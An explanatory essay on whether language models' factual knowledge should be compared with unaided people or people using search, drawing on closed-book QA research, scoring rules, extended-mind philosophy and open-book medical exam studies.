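# Humans with search access as the baseline for judging language model knowledge

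## What is compared when a model's knowledge is set against a person's

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry, football and medieval history, and people often say that the best of them know more than any human. Researchers check this claim by giving people and models the same questions and comparing their scores.

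The result of the comparison depends heavily on what the people may use. An *unaided baseline* is the score of people who answer from memory, with no search engine, books or colleagues. A *search-aided baseline* is the score of people who may use the web and reference works but no language model. A *closed-book* model answers without outside sources, and an *open-book* model has access to them. Both terms come from school exams and also apply to people.

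### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model acquires facts through training. Its builders start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and show the program huge amounts of text with pieces hidden. After each guess at a hidden piece, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right piece a little more probable next time. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates this with a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, with several words blanked out. To fill such gaps well, a model has to store some information about Roosevelt in its weights. After some further training on questions and answers, it can give his date of birth from the question alone. The three Google researchers named this task closed-book question answering. On TriviaQA,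 a collection of quiz-league questions, their smallest model (220 million parameters) got 29.1% right and a model with 11 billion got 50.1%.

Removing facts from the training text shows that a model's knowledge comes from that text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text and asked them factual questions with no supporting passage. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9% on a standard set of factual prompts, compared with 34.7% for a counterpart trained on ordinary text.

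Model size matters because some facts cannot be worked out from others. A model must either have stored the year a bridge opened in its weights or guess. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that a founding year takes about nine bits to store, and cites earlier estimates that a model can hold roughly two to four bits of fact per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and found that, across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, with larger models able to answer questions from more obscure tiers. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

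A model can also encode a fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing word. They counted it as known only if the model answered four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet such models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when answering at once, and 11–12% even when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. Recall failed most often for rare facts. Wikipedia is a favourable test for a model, so the share of facts encoded is probably lower for other kinds of material.

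*Stored knowledge* is measured as what a model can answer from its trained weights alone, with search switched off. A fact that is encoded in the weights but that the model never produces doesn't count, just as an exam gives no marks for a name the student knows but can't recall.

Search changes how a model answers a question without changing its weights. The model writes a query, and the surrounding software sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then search again or answer. A model that issues its own queries and reads pages in this way is a *search agent*. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models closed-book and with search, giving all of them the same search engine. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% closed-book and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%.

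The difference between the two figures does not measure the value of search, because the two conditions used different questions, filtered in different ways. Cheng and colleagues give a direct comparison for one subset of the search questions, on which earlier Gemini models got 30% right without search and 38% with it. A search tool helps only as far as the model can find the right page and combine what it reads.

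### Breadth and depth

The claim that a model knows more than any person is mostly about breadth (passable knowledge of many fields) rather than depth (a high level of knowledge in one field). *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes requirements for "artificial general intelligence", makes the same distinction between versatility and proficiency. It treats general knowledge as the breadth of a system's factual understanding across common sense, culture, science, social science and history.

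A model can score much higher than a specialist across many fields and still score lower in her own. Suppose a test covers forty fields equally. A specialist scores 90% in her own field and 10% in each of the others, for an overall score of 12%. A model scores 60% in every field, so its overall score is 60%. The model's overall score is five times hers, but she beats it by thirty points in the field people would consult her about. The same would be true of a similar specialist in each of the other thirty-nine fields.

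### The four pairings

With two conditions for the model and two for the person, there are four possible comparisons.

| | Unaided person | Search-aided person |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book model | How much each can recall | Whether a model's recall can match a person's looking up |
| Open-book model | How far a model with search outruns human memory | Which of them finds and judges information better |

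The same question can be used for all four. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. One of the questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno.

If neither the model nor the person can search, the question tests whether either remembers the name. Nearly everyone outside Sugeno's field will fail, and a model that succeeds has shown a better memory for obscure prizes. If only the person can search, she will find a list of past winners in a minute or two, and the model can at best match her. If only the model can search, it should win almost every time, though the win reflects access to the list as much as anything about the model. If both can search, both should get it right, and telling them apart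 would take a harder question, one where finding the page or choosing between conflicting pages requires some skill.

Wei and colleagues report results for both a closed-book model and a person with search access. As a quality check, they had another annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, citing sources, and the automatic grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct. The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the full set correctly from memory. The gap is weak evidence about people and models in general, because the questions were selected in two ways that favoured the person. At least one OpenAI model had already failed each question at least once, and the set kept only questions on which two earlier annotators had agreed. The fair pairing depends on the purpose of the comparison, which people disagree about.

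### Accuracy, precision and guessing

*Accuracy* is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so a blank lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. Where a test allows blanks, *precision* is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions attempted.

Accuracy and precision can give very different pictures of the same people. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing on Korean subjects, gave participants thirty minutes per question with any ordinary search engine but no language model. Sixty attempts produced 9 right answers, 7 wrong ones and 44 blanks. Accuracy across all attempts was therefore 15%, while precision, which excludes blanks, was 56%. The lower figure could be cited as evidence that people search poorly, and the blanks as evidence that they mostly know when they have failed.

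Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. In the closed-book part of Cheng and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%). But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of questions, against 1.9% for o3, and had higher precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct (64.3% against 58.2%). In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test across many fields, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly. Of the remaining questions, Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% and GPT-5 to 81%, though both could have abstained.

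A test's scoring can reflect how much worse a wrong answer is than a blank. Wei and colleagues suggest one point for a right answer, nothing for a blank and a penalty of *p* points for a wrong answer. A test-taker who is right with probability *q* then gains *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average by answering, which is positive only when *q* exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the test-taker is more than 90% likely to be right.

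When the research group Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of the SimpleQA test, it tells the model that this is a guessing game with no penalty for errors. That is a reasonable way to find out how much a model can recall. But a cautious person who leaves blanks will score lower on accuracy than a model with the same knowledge that was told to guess, so comparing their scores means little unless both get the same instructions.

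Multiple choice adds another complication. On a test with four options per question, a person who knows nothing will average 25%, the *chance score*. Luck moves the result around: on a hundred questions, a blind guesser will typically land between about 21% and 29%. The usual remedy is the *correction for guessing*:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing sets the score for blind guessing at 0% and a perfect score at 100%. If a person scores 40% on a four-option test and a model scores 70%, the corrected scores are 20% and 60%. The model still scores higher, but its score is now three times the person's instead of less than twice.

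The formula is a version of an older one from educational testing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives it as *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong answers and *C* the number of options per question. An examinee with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a test with five options per question scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. When there are no blanks, dividing the score by the number of questions gives the formula above.

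Frary objects to the name "correction for guessing" because the result is not the score a person would have earned without guessing. The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks at random, but people often know enough to rule out an option. Someone who can eliminate one option on each of fifteen four-option questions, and then guesses, will average five right and ten wrong. The formula gives this person 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points, even though they knew none of the answers.

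Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one. Frary says this of examinees, and Calderon and colleagues found something similar in models. The models handled reversed questions about as well as direct ones when given the options, but generally did worse when they had to supply the name. A corrected multiple-choice score is therefore a poor substitute for a short-answer score.

### What else a human baseline has to fix

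A *superhuman verdict*, a judgement that a model exceeds humans, is complete only when it specifies which humans, with what tools and in how much time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but its requirements for human baselines would suit any subject. A report should give the number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It should also give the time allowed, the resources available (including internet access), the incentives, the summary statistic with its uncertainty, and any difference between the human test and the model's.

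The people in a human baseline can vary widely in expertise. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive capabilities in models, recruited twelve high-school students, twelve doctoral students and twelve IT engineers. It banned search engines and chatbots but allowed calculators and translation software, so its baseline was unaided apart from those tools. *SciPredict* (2026) asks for the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Its human group was mostly people with doctorates, each assigned to questions in their own area, who answered every question twice, the second time with prepared background notes. A model could comfortably outperform the *AwarenessBench* group and still do worse than the *SciPredict* group on the same questions.

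Time and pay affect how hard people try. The *AwarenessBench* participants had up to five hours for the test and received $70 if their answers passed quality checks, which comes to $14 an hour for anyone who used the full time. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how earlier language tests obtained the human scores that models were supposedly beating. Workers on one reading test earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on several others in the same collection earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low rate helps to explain the large gap between people and machines on that reading test, though they had no experiment to prove it. Nobody would accept a model's score if the testers had cut back on effort in the same way. Declerck and colleagues also found that people had often answered only a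 sample of the questions, in the worst case 3% of the set that the models took.

The last setting is whose score counts. Some of the tests that Declerck and colleagues examined averaged the individual scores, and others scored the group's majority vote. If five people each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors are independent, their average score is 70% but their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Real people share misconceptions, so the gain is usually smaller. A tester might instead use the best individual's score, as when chess programs played Garry Kasparov.

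Pooling people's answers matters most when a test measures breadth of knowledge. In the invented forty-field test above, the average specialist and the best specialist both score 12%, while the model scores 60%. If the forty specialists take the test together and each answers the questions in her own field, they score 90%.

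## The arguments for an unaided person and for a person with search

Few testers could assemble forty specialists, but a search engine gives one person access to much of what such specialists have written. Whether a fair test would allow search depends mostly on the purpose of the comparison, but also on how models store information from their training data.

### The case for an unaided person

One argument for an unaided person is that a fair comparison gives both sides the same outside help. A closed-book model has none, so the person should have none either. If only the person can search, she could win entirely because of the web, just as a student who brings notes to an exam may beat a better-prepared student who doesn't.

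Opponents of the unaided baseline mostly attack the premise that a closed-book model has no outside help. They argue that a model trained on a large part of the web is in effect drawing on the web when it answers. The same claim supports comparing the model with a person who has search, and experiments provide some evidence about it.

Another argument is that someone who remembers two facts can notice a connection between them without having suspected it, while a searcher needs some idea of what she is looking for before she can type a query. If a question depends on a connection between two of a thousand relevant pages, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and an ordinary search engine doesn't rank pairs.

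A natural objection is that people search more than once, and a name they find on an early page can improve the next query. Search also leaves the person to combine what it retrieves. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article on learning with AI, makes a similar distinction. It argues that handing retrieval to a tool is often a rational trade-off, but that handing over synthesis and argument lets people skip the effort that builds deep reasoning.

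This works only when the question makes it obvious that a fact is missing, since otherwise nothing prompts her to look. But a model can combine only the facts it recalls, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. It can also combine false memories as easily as true ones. Roberts and colleagues noted that their closed-book model produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

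The argument from breadth is that when a person with search answers questions in forty fields, much of the credit for that breadth belongs to the people who wrote the pages. A library covers more than any of its readers know, yet nobody credits the readers with all of it. Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, gives the example of a man who still knows little about rural communities in Papua New Guinea, even though his favourite library has just acquired a book on them.

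A language model may be more like a library than a reader. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) examines this view, which it calls *bibliotechnism*. On this view, language models are cultural technologies, tools that pass on information as books do. They have no beliefs or intentions, and their words have only derivative meaning, just as the meaning of a printed copy of a sentence depends on the author who first wrote it. If this view is right, testing a model against an unaided person is like testing a library against a reader who isn't allowed to use it.

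The same paper argues that even entirely novel text can be derivatively meaningful, so writing sentences found in no book doesn't by itself make a model a knower. I think defenders of the unaided baseline would do better to drop the question of who is a knower and ask only what the person and the model can each answer without outside sources.

That question has a measurable answer, whatever models turn out to be.

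Another practical reason to keep the unaided score is that people are bad at telling what they know from what they can look up. Cardiff University's *What is Google Doing to Us?* describes nine experiments by Fisher and colleagues. In the first two, searching for explanations online raised people's ratings of their own ability to answer questions on an unrelated topic. The effect remained when the experimenters controlled for time, content and features of the search. Three further experiments pointed to confusion about where the knowledge came from rather than general overconfidence. Asking searchers what they would have known anyway is therefore a poor substitute for testing them without search.

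### The case for a person with search

People often ask whether a model knows more than a person because they are deciding which of the two to rely on. The person they would rely on has references. A lawyer reads the statute before advising, and an engineer looks up the load table. For that decision, the relevant human score is therefore the one achieved with references.

Many professional licensing exams, including the American bar exam, are closed-book, but they test memory partly as a sign of skill. A person who remembers a legal rule has usually practised applying it, while a model's recall may not be evidence of the same skill. A test from memory may therefore be good enough to license a lawyer but not to judge a model. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* questions whether the exam is a good proxy even for people, since its content is too general to be the law of any one state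 and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble legal work. The unaided score is more relevant for work that leaves no time to look things up, such as answering a judge's question in court.

Another argument for giving the person search is that the value of a new tool is the difference it makes to people who already have the old ones. Most people who might consult a model already have a search engine, so comparing the model with someone who lacks one exaggerates what the model would change.

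Comparing the model's score with that of a person using search doesn't measure that change either. Suppose the person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the model answers 60. If the model is right on 25 of the 30 she missed, the two together could reach 95, provided she can tell when to believe it. But the model adds nothing if it is right only on questions she also answered correctly. Measuring uplift requires a trial in which people work with and without the model, with the search-aided score as the starting point.

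### Is training an open book?

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* makes the claim that a model has already read what the searcher would consult. The paper mainly disputes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. It also observes that people take the exam closed-book, while GPT-4 can effectively take it open-book because it has a huge training corpus "largely distilled in its parameters". The score would then overstate the model's legal ability relative to people's.

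The paper's percentiles are consistent with this but don't prove it. Among people who passed the exam, GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice part and about the 15th on the essays. An open book would probably help more with choosing the right rule than with writing a good essay. But essays also require different skills, and the paper questions how graders marked GPT-4's essays.

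Roberts and colleagues had earlier used the opposite comparison. They compared a closed-book model to a student who must memorise everything before the exam, and a model with search to a student with the book open. They also listed ways in which weights differ from a book. Training doesn't guarantee that a model learns any particular fact, nobody can simply correct or delete an entry, and the model doesn't show which source it used.

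An experiment in *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) comes closer to addressing the open-book claim. It used small models called nanochat, whose entire pretraining text is public. The researchers took questions from two standard sets, one made of Google queries and one based on Wikipedia passages, and searched the training text for documents containing the answers. Another language model then checked whether each passage answered the question or merely contained the right words. About two-thirds of the Google questions passed this check.

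Gu and colleagues then asked those questions with and without a passage of about 200 words from the training text. A model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 22.4% correctly from memory and 47.6% with the passage. If the model could already consult its training text while answering, showing it a passage from that text should have made little difference.

The larger models' closed-book accuracy was also more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five. A person with an open book can look up a fact that appears only once, but these models had trouble recalling such facts. The models are tiny by current standards, and today's larger ones retain far more, so the size of the gap won't carry over to them. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that some gap will remain.

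The same experiment shows how much a model's accuracy depends on its training text. On questions whose answers the search hadn't found in that text, the 1.9-billion-parameter model got only 0.8% and 1.5% right on the two sets, by exact match. But people also learn most of their facts from others, and remembering a fact learned earlier is different from looking it up during a test.

The remaining objection is that the model was trained on far more text than a person could read. The nanochat corpus contains 97 million documents, which would take someone about 185 years to read at one a minute without sleeping. This is a good reason not to infer from equal exam scores that a model and a lawyer are equally competent, but a weaker reason to deny that the model answered from memory.

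A stronger version of the complaint is that the exam itself was in the model's training text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. It classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, meaning they had probably leaked into training text. Changing the surface form of questions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points across six models, and by 19.8 points in law.

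Part of that drop could be because the new wording is harder, which a tester could check by giving both versions to people. Either way, a leaked test needs new questions, and letting people search doesn't fix it because they may find the answers online too.

### Whether a person and her sources are one knower

The *extended mind* thesis in the philosophy of mind could change the argument about equal conditions. According to this thesis, things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. If a search engine were part of a person's mind, taking it away would be like removing some of her memory.

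In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue for the thesis using the example of two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. Their principle is that if a process would count as cognitive inside the head, it also counts outside it.

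Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make the notebook a clear case. Otto rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry in the past, which is why he wrote it down. They regard this fourth feature as debatable. The table applies the four features to some other sources. The library and Darwin examples follow Ludwig.

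| Source | Available and regularly used | Easy access | Automatic trust | Accepted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public library | No | No | Not for everything | Mostly no |
| Darwin's birth year, on a habitual Wikipedia user's phone | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Darwin's 1838 post at the Geological Society, on the same phone | Yes | No | Usually | No |
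| A web search on an unfamiliar, contested question | Often | No | Not if she is careful | No |

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their criteria for counting as part of a person's beliefs, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Smartphones have weakened that conclusion. Ludwig takes Otto, the man in their example who uses a notebook as his memory, and imagines him replacing it with a phone that displays the museum's address as the top result. If Otto must have accepted the information in the past for it to count as his belief, then he has forgotten the address, even though he can now find it faster.

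Dropping the requirement also has the odd consequence that someone who constantly checks Wikipedia would have millions of beliefs about birth dates and the coordinates of villages. Ludwig argues that supporters of the extended mind must accept this "explosion of knowledge", while opponents may treat it as a refutation. Even then, the explosion is limited by how easily each fact can be found. Darwin's birth year is in the first sentence of his article, but finding his post at the Geological Society means reading through much of the rest.

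Pedersen and Bjerring get a similar result in *All the (Many, Many) Things We Know* while keeping all four requirements. Their character Lone spends a month copying facts from reliable sources into a searchable document, accepting each one as she pastes it. They assume that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process forms or sustains it. Lone therefore needs only ten minutes with a list of capitals to know every capital in the world, including those she couldn't name without the document.

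Pedersen and Bjerring conclude that there are two concepts of knowledge, extended and non-extended. The distinction is useful even to someone who finds Lone's case absurd, because an unaided test measures non-extended knowledge, and a person can do well on a test of one kind and badly on a test of the other.

Of the conditions for counting a tool as part of the mind, automatic trust is the one web search meets least well. *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge* (Smart and Clowes, 2021) points out that search engines are meant to return pointers to information, which leaves the user to check whether the information is true. A careful searcher compares pages and discards some, so she treats the web less like her own memory than a gullible searcher does. Good searching on hard questions therefore tends not to count as part of the mind.

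Smart and Clowes don't think this rules out every online system. They put ten history questions to Google's direct-answer feature and, to the best of their knowledge, got ten correct answers. They also suggest that careful checking at first can teach people which systems deserve automatic trust later.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the thesis altogether. They accuse its supporters of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that something is part of a mind because it is closely connected to that mind. A nerve, for example, connects to the muscle it controls without being part of the muscle.

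Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition must involve content that doesn't derive from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, but nobody assigns meanings to patterns of firing neurons. They also argue that brains process information by different principles from the devices people use, which is why a brain can recognise a face in varied conditions and a DVD player can't.

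In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind thesis commits the fallacy, but agree that close connection leaves an important question open. They require the whole system to take responsibility for what it means. Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, asks whether Clark and Chalmers's criteria apply generally or just reflect the properties of a notebook. Smart's example is a headset that identifies paintings through online services and displays the title and artist beside each one.

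Clark and Chalmers's argument about function seems stronger than Adams and Aizawa allow, because it relies on what the notebook does for Otto and not just on its being nearby. But it supports the search-aided baseline only for facts that a person can find quickly and trusts without checking, and tests that compare people with strong models mostly use harder questions.

The extended mind thesis also applies to both people and language models. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) gave a GPT-3.5 model access to 58 of Andy Clark's publications and asked whether the archive had become part of an extended system. They identified two obstacles: the model could already answer some questions about Clark's work without the archive, and a separate program, not the model, triggered each search. They concluded that the system did not qualify as extended, though they did not think the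 overlap between the archive and the model's weights ruled it out.

A search agent issues its own queries, which removes at least part of the second obstacle. If a person and her search engine count as one knower, a search agent and its search engine might also count as one. The thesis would then favour letting both sides search over giving search only to the person.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a steel bolt on a seaside footbridge snaps under a load well below its rating. A materials engineer suspects stress corrosion cracking, searches for that phrase and finds the relevant tests within minutes. An outsider searches for "why did a steel bolt snap" and reads about overtightening. Both can search the same web, but only the engineer knows enough to find the relevant part easily.

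A supporter of the unaided baseline can point out that the engineer's advantage came from what she already knew rather than from search, so her score with search partly measures stored knowledge. A supporter of the search-aided baseline can accept this and add that experts do combine what they know with what they look up. Neither can defend a single score for "a person with search" that doesn't specify the person's field.

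If a closed-book model beats the outsider, its advantage may be mainly that it knows one phrase. A tester could check this by giving outsiders the phrase and letting them search again. If their scores rise to the model's level, they lacked only a search term, and if not, they also had trouble understanding or judging what they found.

Suppose a person gets a week to answer and a model gets a minute. In a week, the outsider could take an introductory course and learn the engineer's vocabulary. Her final answer would show what she can find out rather than what she knew at the start. Clark and Chalmers discuss a related case, Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has a slow link to the rest of her mind. They still say Lucy has a belief about the museum's address, but would hesitate if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results. They don't say how many minutes of delay would make retrieval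 a struggle, and it is hard to see how anyone could set that limit.

An unaided person's score depends less on the time allowed than a searcher's, which can keep rising for days. Extra hours help an unaided person with a calculation, but few people who can't recall a prizewinner's name on Monday will remember it by Thursday.

Giving a model and a person the same time limit doesn't make the comparison neutral, because the model reads and writes much faster. The limit should depend on the job, perhaps a minute for someone answering a telephone helpline and a week for someone writing a legal opinion. If the test isn't meant to represent a particular job, the tester can record people's scores after several different lengths of time. Finding that a model's one-minute answers match a specialist's after two hours of searching is useful even if no one has decided which time limit is fair.

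### The baseline depends on the question

The right baseline depends on the purpose. Unaided people are the right comparison for a model's stored knowledge, but someone choosing between a model and a professional needs to know how the professional scores with her usual references and her usual amount of time. Neither score measures what the model would add to her work.

This view doesn't settle how to judge the claim that a model "knows more than any person" when no purpose is given for the comparison. A model might do better than every unaided person but worse than most specialists with search. Both results would be correct, and the view doesn't determine which one should decide whether the model is called "superhuman".

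Knowing what a model will be used for may not settle which person to compare it with. Without a model, someone with a legal problem might have paid a lawyer or searched alone, and the model could be worse than the lawyer but much better than searching alone. It is also unclear what counts as search, now that search engines display answers written by language models above their links. A tester who wants a search-aided baseline has to decide whether to block those answers, but blocking them gives people a worse tool than the one they use at home.

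## How much access to references raises human scores

On second-year medical exams at Imperial College London, students averaged 72% from memory and 86% with the internet, so a model that scored 80% would beat the first average but fall short of the second. The gap is much smaller on other exams, and searching makes people less accurate on some questions. Medical schools and certifying boards gathered most of the evidence before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so their examinees had search engines and reference works that didn't include language model answers.

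### One medical school's exam with and without the internet

During the pandemic, Imperial's medical students sat their 2020 exams remotely, with free use of the internet, journals and lecture notes. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared the 337 second-year students who did so with the 320 who had sat a closed-book exam in 2019. Both exams had 128 five-option multiple-choice questions, mostly on basic science, and allowed about a minute per question. The average score was 72.1% closed-book and 85.7% open-book.

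Two of the researchers sorted the questions into those that only required recalling a fact, such as which receptor a drug acts on, and those that required understanding an idea or applying it to a new case. Scores were higher with internet access on both types, although the two researchers had expected it to help mainly with recall. The average went from 73.0% to 88.7% on recall questions and from 70.4% to 84.4% on understanding and application questions.

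To compare the two gains, Davies and colleagues analysed the results by question rather than by student, counting how many students got each one right. They then modelled the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The open-book exam multiplied the odds by about 2.3 for understanding and application and by about 2.9 for recall. The difference looks larger in odds than in percentage points (15.7 against 14.0) because odds rise steeply as scores approach 100%.

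The evidence that recall gained more is weaker than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest. The model treats every student's answer as a separate trial, but the two exams shared only 16 questions, and the questions varied widely in difficulty. A rough calculation from the reported spreads puts the standard error of the 1.7-point difference at about 4 points, so the choice of questions could easily explain it. The choice of questions is much less likely to explain the overall gain of roughly 14 points, which has a standard error of about 2.

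Other things changed between 2019 and 2020. The students were a different cohort, their teaching moved online in March, after most of it had finished, and nobody watched them during the exam. They also had six weeks' notice of the new format and may have revised differently. But the school had selected both cohorts in the same way, taught them the same course and set the same pass mark.

Imperial's final-year students also took an open-book exam in 2020, and their median mark was the same as the previous year's. They had the same opportunity to collude, so collusion alone doesn't explain the second-year gain well. The final years of the course concentrate on clinical reasoning, where answers are probably harder to look up.

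### The same students in both conditions

A study at Gulf Medical University in the United Arab Emirates avoided the problem of different cohorts. In *The effect of access to electronic resources during examination*, Al-Sharbatti, Hamdy and colleagues (2022) split each of five exams into two parts with equal numbers of questions and equal time. The 390 medical and dental students took both parts on campus under supervision, the first without electronic sources and the second with them. Many used the university's learning platform as well as Google and scientific databases.

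| Exam | Recall, without sources | Recall, with sources | Higher-order, without sources | Higher-order, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral surgery | 56.8% | 65.7% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Orthodontics | 75.1% | 76.3% | 55.7% | 58.0% |
| Final dental exam | 57.9% | 56.5% | 64.1% | 63.5% |
| Respiratory system | 50.4% | 68.6% | 49.6% | 51.1% |
| Final medical exam | 78.8% | 86.5% | 55.8% | 53.8% |

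Recall scores rose significantly in three of the five exams, and higher-order scores in none. This seems to contradict the Imperial result, but the disagreement may partly come from how the studies classified questions. Al-Sharbatti and colleagues counted comprehension questions as lower-order, together with recall, while Davies and colleagues grouped understanding with application.

The overall gain was also small. The paper reports that the average score across all students rose from 57.7% to 63.3% with sources. However, weighting its averages for the five exams by the number of students gives 60.9% with sources, a gain of about 3 points rather than 6.

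The two parts contained different questions, which weakens this design. Al-Sharbatti and colleagues checked that the parts were equally difficult, but their difficulty index is based on students' performance, and students had sources in the second part. Harder questions in the second part could therefore have hidden some of the benefit of having sources. Swapping the two sets of questions for half of the students would have solved this.

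Reviews disagree about whether open-book exams raise or lower scores. Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues (2024), in *STEM exam performance*, pooled eight studies, including the Imperial one, and found that open-book scores averaged 5.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.0). The results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular exam. The quasi-experiments among the eight studies showed a gain of 3.8 points.

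*Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies and found that students tended to perform better in closed-book exams, particularly when they had prepared more for them. Students who expect to have the book may revise less, which can cancel the benefit of having it. This matters less for human baselines, since testers usually recruit people for what they already know and don't give them a term to revise. *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* (Ahmed, Khayal and colleagues, 2024) favours open-book exams, but the 13 publications it covers include both the Imperial study and Durning and colleagues' review, so it adds little independent evidence on scores.

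### Practising doctors and the cost in time

Most human baselines for advanced questions use qualified people, not students who are still learning the subject. In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 American physicians to take a version of their recertification exam with or without UpToDate, an online clinical reference. Those with the reference spent an average of 110.3 seconds on each question, 39% longer than the 79.2 seconds spent by those without it.

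According to I.M. Matters' *'Open-book' format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), doctors in the trial opened the reference for 45% of the questions, and only 54% of those surveyed felt they had enough time to look things up. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which ran the trial and gives its own account in ABIM (2017), expected the reference to have little effect on the pass rate.

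Scores can rise while the pass rate stays steady, because extra marks for people who would have passed anyway don't change how many pass. Kuehn (2017) reported for Medscape that the reference helped more capable doctors more. The questions also became slightly better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Knowing medicine seems to have helped the doctors use the reference, just as knowing the term "stress corrosion cracking" helps the engineer.

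Physicians scored higher on a real recertification exam when they had access to references. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) compared scores for 546 physicians in one medical subspecialty, adjusting for their initial certification exam scores. The average was 534 with references and 473 without, on the exam's own scale. Physicians with references were also 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left, so a tighter time limit might well have reduced their advantage.

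Family doctors in the United States can choose between a one-day closed-book exam, with 1.3 minutes per question, and a series of online questions over several years, with references and up to five minutes each. *Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale* (O'Neill, Stelter and Wang, 2024) compared the difficulty of 298 questions in the two formats. With references and more time, 43% of the questions became easier, 20% became harder and 37% showed no significant change.

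Two physicians then looked for reasons why some questions became easier with references and others became harder. Almost all the questions that became easier had answers that a doctor could find in two or three minutes, often by typing key words from the question into a search engine. Most of those that became harder described complicated patients and needed several layers of searching, which was difficult to finish in five minutes. The method measures each question's difficulty relative to the others, so a question can count as harder just because references helped with it less than with the rest.

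The online format also seems to favour stronger doctors. Almanac's *Changes in Family Medicine Certification Examination Performance in Longitudinal Assessment* (2025) summarises a study in which doctors using the online format scored 39 points higher than a model based on the one-day exam predicted. Those who did well beat their predictions by 100 points, while those predicted to fail did worse than predicted. The researchers credit repeated practice and immediate feedback, so not all of the gain comes from looking things up.

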